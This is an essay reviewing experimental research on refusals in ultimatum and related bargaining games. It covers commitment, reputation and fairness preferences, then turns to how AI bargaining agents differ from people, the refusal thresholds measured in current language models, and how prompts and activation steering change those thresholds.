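If everyone wants only money, a responder who alone can commit should demand 10 euros, because the proposer can't get more than 2 by turning her down. The same should happen when both can commit, because whatever she does, the proposer does at least as well by waiting as by committing. Suppose he commits to 6 euros and finds that she has committed to 7. The demands add up to 13, so there is no deal and he gets 2. If he had waited, he could have offered her 7 and kept 5. If she had committed to only 5, he could have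 offered her that and kept 7.

No responder demanded 10. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment at 6.4 euros, but their method treats a commitment of 6 as anywhere between 6 and 6.99, so the amounts people entered probably averaged about 6, an even split. When only responders could commit, about a fifth of them asked for 7 or more. When both sides could, nearly everyone ended up choosing 5 or 6, including the proposers who had no reason to commit.

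Commitment still raised responders' earnings. By the last round, they were earning an estimated 2.3 euros more than in the ordinary game when only they could commit, and 2.4 euros more when both sides could. Proposers earned about the same in all three versions. The responders' extra money came almost entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed. Commitment raised the chance of agreement by 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and by 26 points when both could. With 10 euros at stake in each deal, those increases are worth 2.1 and 2.6 euros per pair. In the late rounds, pairs collected nearly 100% of the available money in both versions with commitment, while responders in the ordinary game continued to refuse some offers.

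A visible threshold raised responders' earnings, as the commitment argument predicts, but largely because proposers no longer had to guess what responders would accept. It did not let responders take most of the money. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their results show no significant difference between the two.

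One reason for responders to limit their demands is that proposers can refuse too. A demand for 10 euros leaves the proposer with 2 whether he agrees or not, so he loses nothing by refusing to punish the responder. If proposers had the envy weights in Fehr and Schmidt's four-type mix, the highest demand they would accept would be 10, 8, 7 or 6 euros, depending on their type. A responder would then earn 3 euros on average by demanding 10, 4.80 by demanding 8 and 6.30 by demanding 7. Demanding half would earn her 6 euros for certain, only 0.30 less than demanding 7.

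Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that inequity aversion is the whole explanation, because proposers in the ordinary game faced similar incentives and asked for more. Some of that difference may come from the 2 euros that proposers keep when there is no deal. If the responders are the same four types, a selfish proposer in the ordinary game does best by keeping 8 euros, while a responder who can commit does best by demanding 7. But responders asked for less than 7, and inequity aversion doesn't easily explain why proposers committed when they could have waited. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. People may feel ill will toward someone who restricts their options, or they may want both sides to have similar freedom of choice. Either would make a moderate commitment safer than an aggressive one.

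They also describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which a delegate bargained for one of the players. When the other side could see the delegate's incentives, the player who sent the delegate did better, whether as proposer or responder.

Outside the laboratory, most commitments can be broken. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. If a responder announces a minimum of 5 units with a penalty of 2, she still gains 2 by accepting an offer of 4, so the proposer has little reason to believe she would refuse it. With a penalty of 5, she would lose 1 by accepting, so her threat is credible even if she cares only about money.

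Proposers were more likely to give way to fully credible commitments, yet fewer than 40% of responders made one. Women and inequity-averse people were especially likely to choose penalties that were too small. Perhaps the inequity-averse people trusted their own dislike of unfair offers to keep them firm, although proposers could see only the penalty. Chen and colleagues also tested whether people chose weak penalties to leave room for a deal, by telling some responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept. The results made that explanation look unlikely. People don't seem to be very good at using commitment deliberately, even when it pays, which makes it less likely that they refuse low offers in private games as part of a conscious commitment strategy.

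### Misfire or preference

Reputation can explain less than half of human refusal behaviour on either of two measures. It accounts for about a quarter of the average threshold in Fehr and Fischbacher's games. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, between 40% and 47% of refusals disappeared when nobody else could find out, but that share includes people who only wanted to send a message.

Fehr and Henrich think people adjust too quickly and too sensibly for the remaining refusals to be, as some believe, a misfire of instincts formed in small groups. People change the lowest offer they will accept as soon as records become visible, and they refuse less often when another responder might accept. When the cost of rewarding and punishing a partner rose fivefold in another experiment they describe, people immediately did less of both, before they could have learned from experience.

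Fehr and Henrich also considered whether people doubt that a game is really anonymous. After a series of anonymous games with changing partners, they asked 120 participants whether they had believed the instructions, and 96% said yes. But someone who was only 90% sure would probably also say yes, and a 10% doubt can be enough to justify refusing. Suppose that turning down $20 would raise each of ten later offers from $20 to $40 if others found out. The refusal costs $20 and might bring in $200, so it pays on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. An instinct that errs on the side of refusing could therefore be well designed and still lose money in a game that really is private.

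Güney and Newell cite researchers who make a related argument, that people respond to faint cues of being watched. In one experiment, a picture of eyes on a computer screen made people more generous. Fehr and Henrich reply that claims about unconscious mechanisms are hard to refute when nobody says how the mechanisms work. They add that our ancestors also dealt with people they would never see again, so evolution should have equipped us to switch the behaviour off completely when we don't expect future dealings. They also point out that many other primates live in small groups and meet repeatedly but don't behave this way. This suggests that repeated meetings alone don't produce the habit, though they may still have contributed to it in humans, who can also gossip.

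The quick adjustments rule out the crude version of the misfire theory, in which people can't tell a private game from a public one. But people may still have a default that adjusts only partly, so that a threshold drops from 4 to 3 when it should drop to almost nothing.

Fehr and Fischbacher prefer a cultural explanation. Groups whose members punish unfairness may cooperate better and outcompete other groups, which then adopt their norms. To support the idea that people have a general taste for punishment, they describe an experiment in which one person divided 100 units with another who had none. A bystander with 50 units watched and could pay to punish the divider, who lost three units for each unit the bystander spent. When the recipient got less than half, 55% of bystanders paid, although nobody had treated them badly. Fehr and Fischbacher concede that the evidence for selection between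 groups is suggestive but not conclusive.

When people refuse unfair offers even though their reputation isn't at stake, this could be both a misfire and a preference, since evolution could have mistakenly given people a real taste for refusing. Whatever its origin, the behaviour looks mostly like a preference. People refuse less often when refusing can't hurt the proposer and when the proposer didn't choose the offer. In the related punishment experiment, people also punished less when punishing cost more.

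It is less clear what the preference is for. Buskens and colleagues used a separate task to measure how much weight people gave to others' payoffs. Those who gave others more weight refused 46% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 27% for the more self-interested, which suggests that fairness matters. However, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) found no such relationship in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*. Buskens and colleagues tentatively conclude that people want to retaliate against bad treatment more than they want equal payoffs. In their data, refusal was more closely related to anger than to envy, and the anger seemed to persist after a refusal had left both players with nothing.

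## What changes when the responder is an AI agent

A person who refuses bad offers gets better ones when proposers can sense her temper or have heard how she behaved before. An AI agent that refuses the same offers has no temper to sense and may have no history that anyone can look up. But its operator can let strangers test it and can run thousands of copies of it. Some of these differences make refusing more valuable for an agent than for a person, and others make it less valuable.

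### Testing a policy before making an offer

A threshold above the going rate benefits a responder only if proposers are likely to know about it in advance. An AI agent's clearest advantage is that a proposer could learn its threshold by making practice offers to a copy of it. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, did something close to this with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. In their experiment at the University of Osaka, 78 people bargained over 100 points, some with each other and some with the model. A player who refused the opening offer could make a counteroffer, and if that was refused too, the first player made a final offer. Each delay reduced what both players would receive. Separately, the researchers presented the model with every opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each, and recorded its answers. Nobody lost a deal in those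 10,100 trials, and a human responder would soon have realised what they were for.

The model was also very consistent, offering 40 points in 253 of the 260 games where it made the opening offer. Proposers can quickly learn such a consistent policy. This helps an agent with a strict threshold, but it also lets proposers learn the lowest offer the agent will accept.

Testing is useful only if the policy that proposers test is the one they will later face. The participants in Osaka knew which model they were playing but hadn't seen its instructions, and different instructions might have given it a different threshold. A responder who wanted to bluff could let proposers test a strict agent and then send a lenient one. People find anger at least somewhat hard to fake, whereas a language model can announce a 40% minimum at no cost, whatever its real rule is. Proposers have little reason to believe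 the announcement without proof of what the agent is running. (Such proof would also let agents make commitments that depend on one another's.)

### Memory and identity

A reputation helps only if proposers can connect today's responder with past refusals. People keep their names and faces from one deal to the next. An agent's operator can give it a new account name, switch to a newer model or rewrite its instructions, and its record may then be a poor guide to what it will do. But an operator who wanted a reputation could keep the agent's identity stable and publish every offer it had accepted or refused. Proposers would then know far more about the agent than they usually learn about a person through gossip.

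A fixed threshold works even if the agent has no memory, so the memory that matters here is the proposers'. In Osaka, the model remembered the earlier stages of a game but nothing from previous games, so only the participants could learn about their opponent over the ten games. Such an agent cannot deliberately build a reputation by refusing early on and then give in when it knows it is playing the last game. With a fixed threshold, it behaves like a committed responder and keeps refusing offers below that threshold even in a private, final game, where refusing only loses money.

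### Who can change the rule

Software can bind an agent more easily than Schelling's bet could bind his house buyer. In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, the program blocked any deal below the responder's announced minimum, which she could later raise but not lower. An operator could impose the same restriction on an agent.

An agent's minimum works as a commitment only if the principal can't lower it after an offer arrives, and proposers can check that she can't. If she can lower it, a proposer who makes a low offer will expect her to do so, because by then she would rather have the money. This is less of a problem for a person who rejects low offers out of anger, because a temper can't be switched off so easily.

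### Many copies of one policy

When a thousand copies of an agent run the same policy, proposers can learn something about all of them from one copy's refusal. Suppose, as in the earlier example of reputation, that turning down $20 raises later offers from $20 to $40. A person recovers the lost $20 in her next game. If news of one copy's refusal raises the next offer to each of the thousand copies, that refusal costs $20 and brings in $20,000. A company that owns all the copies receives the full $20,000, but if each copy works for a different principal, the one who lost the $20 receives only $20 of it.

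Copies of the same agent could also avoid undercutting one another. People refuse much less often when another responder might take the deal, so proposers facing several responders can safely offer less. Five agents with the same fixed threshold would all refuse any offer below it, so a proposer couldn't use competition among them to offer less. That protection would end as soon as one competitor used an agent with a lower threshold. A shared threshold that is too high would also lose deals for every principal who uses it.

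*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models how agents with a shared policy might change the behaviour of the people around them. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who never swap roles. Proposers offer either 50% or 10% of the sum. Strict responders accept only 50%, while lenient ones accept either offer. From time to time, someone compares earnings with a randomly chosen human or AI in their own group and may copy that member's strategy. Under weak selection people copy almost at random, and under strong selection they nearly always copy whoever earns more. The AI agents never change strategy. Song and colleagues calculated how much of the time each group would spend being fair or unfair in the very long run.

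Without AI agents, people mostly settle on low offers that nobody refuses. Under weak selection, a single AI proposer that always offers half was enough to make the human proposers fair, but the human responders became only partly strict. Strict and lenient responders both accept fair offers, but only lenient ones accept low offers, so a responder earns no more by becoming strict. As long as human responders are lenient, a human proposer keeps 90% by making a low offer and 50% by making a fair one. Under strong selection, such AI proposers had no effect on either group.

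AI responders that demand half are more effective because they make low offers fail. Under weak selection, one was enough to make both proposers and responders fair. Under the strongest selection Song and colleagues tried, it took about 58 of these responders, or a mixture such as 20 of them and 38 generous proposers.

They also designed a predicting proposer, which knows each responder's threshold and offers exactly that, so strict responders get half and lenient ones get 10%. About eight of these were enough under strong selection. Predicting proposers work by making lenient responders earn less than strict ones. If all 100 human proposers offer half, adding eight predicting proposers reduces a lenient responder's average share to 47%, while a strict one still gets 50%. But if the human proposers all offer 10%, the same eight leave a strict responder with only 3.7% on average, while a lenient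 one gets 10%. Strict responders would then earn more only if there were more than 25 predicting proposers. A few predicting proposers can therefore protect a fair norm much more easily than they can create one.

The figures of 58 and eight are probably too low. With 58 strict agents and 100 lenient people, a low offer is accepted 100 times out of 158, so it earns the proposer an average of 57% of the sum, compared with 50% for a fair offer. Low offers earn less than fair ones only when there are more than 80 strict agents. Solving the model's equations as printed gives a tipping point of about 76 strict responders, or 13 predicting proposers. Rounding error may explain the difference, because some of the probabilities are smaller than one in 10^40. With probabilities that small, a real population would stay in whichever state it started in. The model is more useful for ranking the three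 kinds of agent, and the correction doesn't change the ranking.

### Would people copy the agents?

A single strict responder has an effect under weak selection almost entirely because people copy it. One strict agent among 101 responders barely changes what a low offer earns. But when every proposer offers half, strict and lenient responders earn the same, and an agent that never changes always gives people an example of strictness to copy. If people copied only other people, the number of strict responders would drift up and down at random, much as the number of lenient players did in the model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund.

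To copy an agent in this way, a person would have to see its threshold and earnings and treat the agent as a guide to her own behavior. The model assumes that people copy agents as readily as they copy one another. Without that assumption, proposers would still learn to offer half if there were more than 80 strict agents, because low offers would lose money. But human responders would have no particular reason to become strict, so the fair offers would depend on keeping the agents in place.

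The model also assumes that predictions are always right. Suppose a predicting proposer mistakes strict responders for lenient ones, and lenient for strict, a fifth of the time. Some strict responders then receive low offers and refuse them, while some lenient ones are offered half. Among stingy human proposers, the number of predicting agents needed for strict responders to earn more than lenient ones rises from 26 to 46. The model allows only two thresholds. If a responder's threshold were 25%, as a human-like one might be, a proposer following the same rule would offer 25%.

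Song and colleagues report that fair behaviour took over almost completely in about 88% of the settings they tried with fixed agents and about 50% of those with predicting proposers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first set of trials included up to 100 AI agents in each role and the second included AI agents only as proposers.

Enforcement also costs money. On a $100 deal, each refusal of a 10% offer costs the agent's principal $10. If offers later rise to 50%, every responder gains $40 a deal, including those who never refused anything. Each principal would therefore do better to use a lenient agent and let other people's agents refuse, unless offers would rise only if her own agent refused too. A regulator might still pay for strict agents, as might a company with enough of them to collect much of the gain, but an ordinary customer has little reason to. By contrast,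 principals profit from using proposers that accurately predict what responders will accept, because these proposers never lose a deal or offer more than they must. Song and colleagues acknowledge that AI interventions have costs but leave them out of the model.

### Refusing with someone else's money

A person who turns down $20 in anger gives up her own money and may well think the refusal was worth it. If an agent copies her threshold for refusing offers, it gives up its principal's money instead, and a principal who cares only about money gains nothing from the refusal unless later offers improve.

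Onlookers don't seem to object more to a refusal by an AI agent than to one by a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, had 1,505 Americans rate how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split in an ultimatum game. Some rated refusals by a person, and others rated refusals by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought others would say. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, although Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the model's refusals to seem less appropriate. The largest gap for any single split was about 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was not significant after correcting for testing eleven splits.

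People were more critical of models that divided money. In a companion experiment with 1,153 people in Britain, the recipient had no power to refuse. Participants rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model chose them than when a person did. They seem to care which role a machine plays, and they accept machines that refuse on someone's behalf. The ratings suggest that an agent's refusals wouldn't cause special outrage, but the raters had no money at stake in the refusals, and a principal who has just lost a deal might feel differently.

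In an older study of human delegates, *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers in an ultimatum game got a larger share of the money when a delegate made the offer for them, even though the delegate did nothing to bind them. Responders who used a delegate got a larger share only when proposers could see the delegate's incentives. When the incentives were hidden, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. By analogy, someone who sends an AI agent with secret instructions could get worse offers than if she had bargained herself.

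The Osaka results are consistent with this. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 points to the model. They offered people an even split 27 times out of 130, but offered the model one only nine times out of 130. The model accepted opening offers below half about as often as people did (about 82% of the time, compared with 85% for people responding to other people). People may have offered the model less partly because they lacked sympathy for a machine, since the points it earned in this version of the game were worth nothing to anyone.

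Fu and colleagues tested that possibility with a second version, in which a participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what an AI agent had earned against somebody else. Taking points from the agent could now cost another person money. Participants offered the agent about as much as before, an average of 38.3 points, but they refused its offers much less often. When the agent offered less than half, people accepted 86.0% of the time if its points benefited nobody and 97.6% if they might go to another participant.

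That difference rests on only 26 people in each version, who each answered about five offers, nearly all for 40 points, which is not very unfair. Participants also had to infer from the rules about their own pay that the model's points could go to someone else. Even so, the result makes sense. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) suggests that proposers may gain from using human delegates because a responder who refuses also punishes the innocent delegate. An AI delegate has no pay to lose, but people may still be reluctant to refuse if they think of the person behind it.

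Most commercial agents bargain on someone's behalf, so refusal rates from games against a machine that represents nobody may be too high for them to copy. An agent would also need to know whether its counterpart was a person, a machine or a machine acting for a person, because people treat the three differently.

Delegates may also be less careful with money than the people they represent. Fershtman studied a trust game in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and someone then decides how much to send back. Recipients who decided for themselves returned an average of 25% of the money, while neutral delegates paid a fixed fee returned 56%. The groups were small (10 and 15 observations), but a delegate with nothing to lose could refuse offers just as freely.

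In Osaka, GPT-5.4 refused 41 opening offers and made counteroffers. In 40 of those cases, it would have ended up with less than it had turned down, even if the other player had accepted its counteroffer. On average it asked for about 41 points, which the delay reduced to about 17. People did the same in 11 of the 15 cases where they turned down another person's opening offer, and in all 18 where they turned down the model's offer in the version where the model's points benefited nobody. A principal might be less willing to forgive such refusals from software she was paying for than from herself.

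The table lists the main differences between an AI agent and a human responder, and how each affects the value of a refusal policy.

| Difference from a human responder | Effect on the value of refusing | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers can test the policy in advance | Raises it | The tested policy must be the one that runs |
| The principal can keep the instructions secret | Lowers it | Proposers may assume that the agent is soft |
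| The operator can publish a complete record | Raises it | The agent must keep the same identity and policy |
| The operator can rename or replace the agent | Lowers it | Past refusals no longer predict future ones |
| Software can block deals below a minimum | Raises it | The principal must be unable to override the block |
| Many copies share one policy | Raises it for the group | A single principal may pay for gains that go to others |
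| Many copies share one mistake | Lowers it | A bad threshold loses deals for everyone who uses it |
| People offer AI agents less to begin with | Raises it if proposers know the threshold, lowers it if they don't | There is more to gain from a better offer, but a hidden threshold causes more refusals |
| The principal bears the cost of refusing | Lowers it | She may get no satisfaction from punishing an unfair proposer |

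## The refusal thresholds of current language models

A language model can acquire a refusal threshold without anyone choosing one, because it learns from human-written text and human ratings of its answers. A developer could also train a bargaining agent directly on records of human deals. Either way, the agent's threshold will depend on how people behaved when they produced the data, and people behave differently when they know an AI is learning from them.

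### How human refusals enter training

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers each, ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. They told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. Compared with the control group, these participants refused more offers of $3 or less and about the same number of higher offers.

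People in the first experiment could expect to profit from a fairer AI, so a second experiment added a group who would never meet the AI they were training. This group also refused more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people training an AI for themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make AI fair even when only others benefit.

Participants gave up little money by refusing, though. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost 15 cents if the computer picked that round, and less than a cent on average. They also had no information about how the AI would learn from their choices, and may not have been thinking about its future. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a news release about later experiments, Kool says the setting may simply have brought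 out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports those later experiments. When participants returned for a second session, the researchers told them that no AI was learning from them any more. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept their stricter behaviour, which looks more like a habit than a teaching strategy.

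The effect of these refusals on a model depends on which role it learns. An AI proposer that learns from them will offer more because low offers fail, which seems to be what the participants wanted. But suppose someone would normally accept $3 out of $10 and refuses it only to teach a proposer to offer more. An AI responder that copies her will refuse $3 in every later deal, including private ones where there is nobody to teach.

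Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, studied people whose responses to offers trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from others. The participants refused unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have earned them more money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. An agent trained this way could learn refusals that didn't benefit even the people who made them, which is one way imitation could make an agent spiteful.

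Telling people about the training may change the data, but privacy rules increasingly require disclosure and consent, as Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* It would be safer for a developer to compare informed users with a control group and correct for the difference than to withhold the information.

It is unclear how much this affects general-purpose chatbots, which learn mostly from ordinary text and not from ultimatum games. Finding their refusal thresholds requires testing them.

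### The minimum shares that models state

Early results suggested that models were much less inclined than people to refuse unfair offers. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* reports that GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, advised refusing unfair offers at most 10% of the time, compared with a human refusal rate of 40%. It almost never advised giving up money to avoid an unequal split when no other person had proposed it, so its few refusals were a response to unfair treatment, as most human refusals seem to be.

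Newer models vary much more. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models released between late 2023 and 2025. The sum to be split ranged from $10 to $10,000, and each side could be a person or an AI. The model gave advice when its side was a person and played for itself when its side was an AI. As a proposer, it suggested a split, and as a responder, it named the lowest share it would accept or recommend accepting. The researchers asked each question at least 50 times, in a new conversation each time.

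They describe three modes of play. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model plays to maximise its money, so it offers little and accepts almost anything. In "human mode", it makes fairly even offers and refuses low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away more than half. The same model can switch modes when the stakes or the players change, so the averages below combine different kinds of behaviour.

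| Model | Average minimum as responder | Average offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 62% |

The averages hide large differences, as Meta's two Llama models show. When the larger model played for itself against another AI, its estimated minimum rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. In the same situation, the smaller model's minimum fell from about 23% of $10 to almost nothing at $10,000. When a person was on either side, though, the smaller model's minimum was at least half.

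Models usually gave the risk of refusal as the main reason for their over-generous offers, so the offers don't seem to come from generosity. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to make acceptance more likely, although an even split would have met Mistral's own average minimum. Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its offer.

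The DeepSeek model advised people to offer an AI about 10%, whatever the stakes. When it was the AI responding to a person, its minimum ranged from roughly 13% to 27%, depending on the sum, so it would have refused every offer it recommended. A model's thresholds are therefore a poor guide to what it expects from others, and vice versa.

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (June 2026), Gu repeated the experiment with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. The results look much more human. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, and the extreme modes had disappeared.

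All five also set a higher minimum when acting for a person than when acting for themselves, by between 11 and 26 percentage points. In Araujo and Uhlig's earlier study, five of the six models set a lower minimum for a person. On a $100 deal, an agent might now require $11 to $26 more for a customer than for itself. The higher minimum would help the customer only if proposers knew about it.

Gu argues that repeated training on human feedback has led the models to behave as if they were human. One of Gu's reasons is that they respond to a human presence even when they aren't working for anyone, which loyalty to a client can't explain. A simpler explanation is that mentioning a person in the question may lead the model to repeat advice that people wrote for one another, which probably includes standing up for yourself. The pattern of thresholds fits both explanations.

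The minimum share that all five products would accept also fell as the stakes rose. Gu considers this consistent with rational behaviour, but a pure money-maximiser would accept any positive share at any stake. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't predict a change either, because its threshold is a fixed share of the sum. The products behaved more like people, who refuse less often when more money is involved.

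Asking a model for its minimum may not reveal what it would do with a real offer. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B specific offers out of 100 tokens, and it began accepting at around 30. Araujo and Uhlig's estimates imply that the same model would state a minimum of only about 4% when playing for itself against a person over $100. The studies also differed in wording and currency, which may explain part of the gap. Still, making an agent actual offers is the better way to find its threshold.

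None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. GPT-5.4, from the Osaka experiment, is newer, but it could answer a bad offer with a counteroffer, so we can't infer from its refusals how it would respond to a final offer.

### A preference or a memorised boundary

A model that reliably refuses low offers may have learned from descriptions of the ultimatum game that people refuse less than about a third of the total, and may apply that threshold regardless of the payoff from refusing. Bin Tareaf designed a test to distinguish this from refusal that depends on the outcome, and ran it in 2026 on twelve small open models released between 2023 and 2025.

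The test used nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100. Each model responded to every offer twenty times per run in the ordinary game, and again in a version where refusing earned the responder 40 points. In the second version, a money-maximiser refuses anything below 40, while a model with a memorised cut-off of about 30 accepts 33 and 37. Both refuse offers below 30 and accept offers above 40, so only the offers in between distinguish them. Bin Tareaf had first let the models play against copies of themselves, but seven of the nine models never received an offer in that range.

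The table shows how the models' thresholds responded when refusing became advantageous. A threshold here is the highest offer a model tended to refuse, following Bin Tareaf's description of the threshold for Qwen3-32B.

| Result when refusing pays 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoff requires it | R1-Distill 7B (refused 10 to 37, accepted 40 and above) |
| Threshold rose, but not to the required place, by Bin Tareaf's count | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
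| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Threshold stayed the same | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Threshold appeared for the first time | Qwen3-32B (none to 30) |
| No threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

Some of these models hardly varied their answers with the offer. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 refused almost every offer in the ordinary game, where refusing earns nothing. Mistral's threshold fell by only one step on the schedule, which could be chance.

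An average refusal rate would hide most of this. Four imaginary agents each receive all nine offers once. The first wants only money. The second always refuses offers of 30 points or less. The third ignores the offer and refuses at random, four times in nine. The fourth has Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, with an envy weight of 0.9 and a guilt weight of zero, so its threshold is about 32 points in the ordinary game and about 46 when refusing pays 40.

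| Agent | Offers refused, ordinary game | Offers refused when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fixed cut-off | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Refuses at random | 4 of 9 on average | 4 of 9 on average |
| Inequity-averse | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

In the ordinary game, three of the agents have the same refusal rate, but only the inequity-averse agent has a preference about who gets what. Changing the payoff distinguishes it from the other two. The fixed cut-off agent and the random agent can then be told apart by which offers they refused. A researcher therefore needs to know the refusal rate at each offer, under at least two payoffs.

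An average can also make a model that ignores incentives seem to follow them closely. If refusing pays 40, an agent that refuses every offer does as well as possible on seven of the nine offers, counting the offer of 40 as a tie. In the ordinary game, where refusing pays nothing, the same agent would never earn anything.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold. When refusing earned 40 points, the model refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was therefore close to the human one, although refusing every offer below 40 would have earned it more.

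Guilt could also produce this behaviour. Refusing leaves the responder with 40 points and the proposer with none. If the responder has a guilt weight of 0.2 and no envy, being 40 points ahead reduces her utility by 8, so refusing is worth 32 to her. She would refuse 30 and accept 33, just as the model did. A further test could distinguish the two explanations by giving the responder 20 points for refusing instead of 40. A memorised threshold would stay near 30, but the guilty responder would accept anything above 16.

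Bin Tareaf also judges thresholds by whether they maximise money, but an agent that cares about fairness could reasonably have different ones. Qwen3-14B's thresholds match those expected of a responder with an envy weight of 0.6 and a guilt weight of 0.5, whose cut-offs would be about 27 and 36. Qwen2.5-7B's match an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.2, which give cut-offs of about 33 and 44. This is weak evidence that the models have such preferences, since two adjustable weights can fit many pairs of thresholds. Still, missing the money-maximising answer doesn't prove that a model is confused. Qwen2.5-7B lost no money by refusing 40, because accepting would have earned it the same amount.

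R1-Distill was the only model in the test that had been through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. It is a small model trained on the answers of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning may explain its success, but one model isn't enough to show that, and Bin Tareaf had switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models.

A model's ability to name the game when asked did not predict its behavior, but small changes in presentation sometimes had a large effect. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate, swapping the order of the two options reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A threshold measured with one prompt may therefore change when the prompt is reworded, so testers should vary the wording as well as the payoffs.

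### How AI proposers respond to possible refusal

Researchers can check whether AI proposers account for possible refusals by comparing their offers in the ultimatum game with their offers in the dictator game, where the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives. A proposer that accounts for refusals should offer more in the ultimatum game, as people generally do.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared what ten models offered when the other player could refuse (the ultimatum game) and when they could not (the dictator game). The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and they asked each model 150 times under every combination of game, stake and starting wealth. Five models offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini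 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered more in the dictator game.

Offering half in both games could reflect a strong sense of fairness, but offering more to someone who can't refuse is harder to justify. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five models don't distinguish between the two games. Newer models generally did better, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passing where GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had failed. But the oldest model in the group also passed, and Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest, failed.

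DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook proposer. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee, though it often offered more. Before answering, it wrote out reasoning about how little it could offer without risking a refusal. A responder with a known threshold would have a good chance of getting a better offer from a proposer like that.

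The same threshold would mostly cause deals to fail against a proposer that ignores the possibility of refusal. But the comparison doesn't show how these models would react to a responder who announced a minimum. A model might overlook a general right to refuse and still respond sensibly to being told that the other side will accept no less than 40%.

Irrelevant details also affected the offers. Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share when the prompt mentioned that they already had 493 rupees, although starting wealth made no significant difference to people in the study that the experiment copied. Seven models offered more when they were told to decide as a human would, and most of those seven had already been offering more than people do. If a proposer's offers depend on such details, a responder will find it harder to predict what her threshold will achieve.

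### Setting a threshold on purpose

An operator can change a model's refusal threshold, most easily through the prompt. When Fan and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to be altruistic, it accepted offers as low as 10 tokens out of 100, compared with about 30 before. They got finer control by showing the model six worked examples with reasoning and varying how many ended in acceptance, which moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40 tokens.

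They also changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. They recorded the activity in one of the model's 80 layers while it responded to offers of different sizes, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the model would accept or refuse. The probe correctly classified 82% of decisions outside its training data. It also identified a direction in the activity that separated acceptance from refusal. The researchers could set the threshold anywhere between about 30 and 60 tokens by pushing the activity along that direction while the model processed a new offer.

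It is less clear what they were adjusting. They labelled acceptance as high altruism and refusal as low altruism, but a completely selfish responder would also accept every offer. A threshold of 60 also means refusing an even split, which envy can't explain. The probe may just have picked up how inclined the model is to agree. And because refusing always paid nothing in these games, the results don't show whether a steered threshold would adjust to a better outside option.

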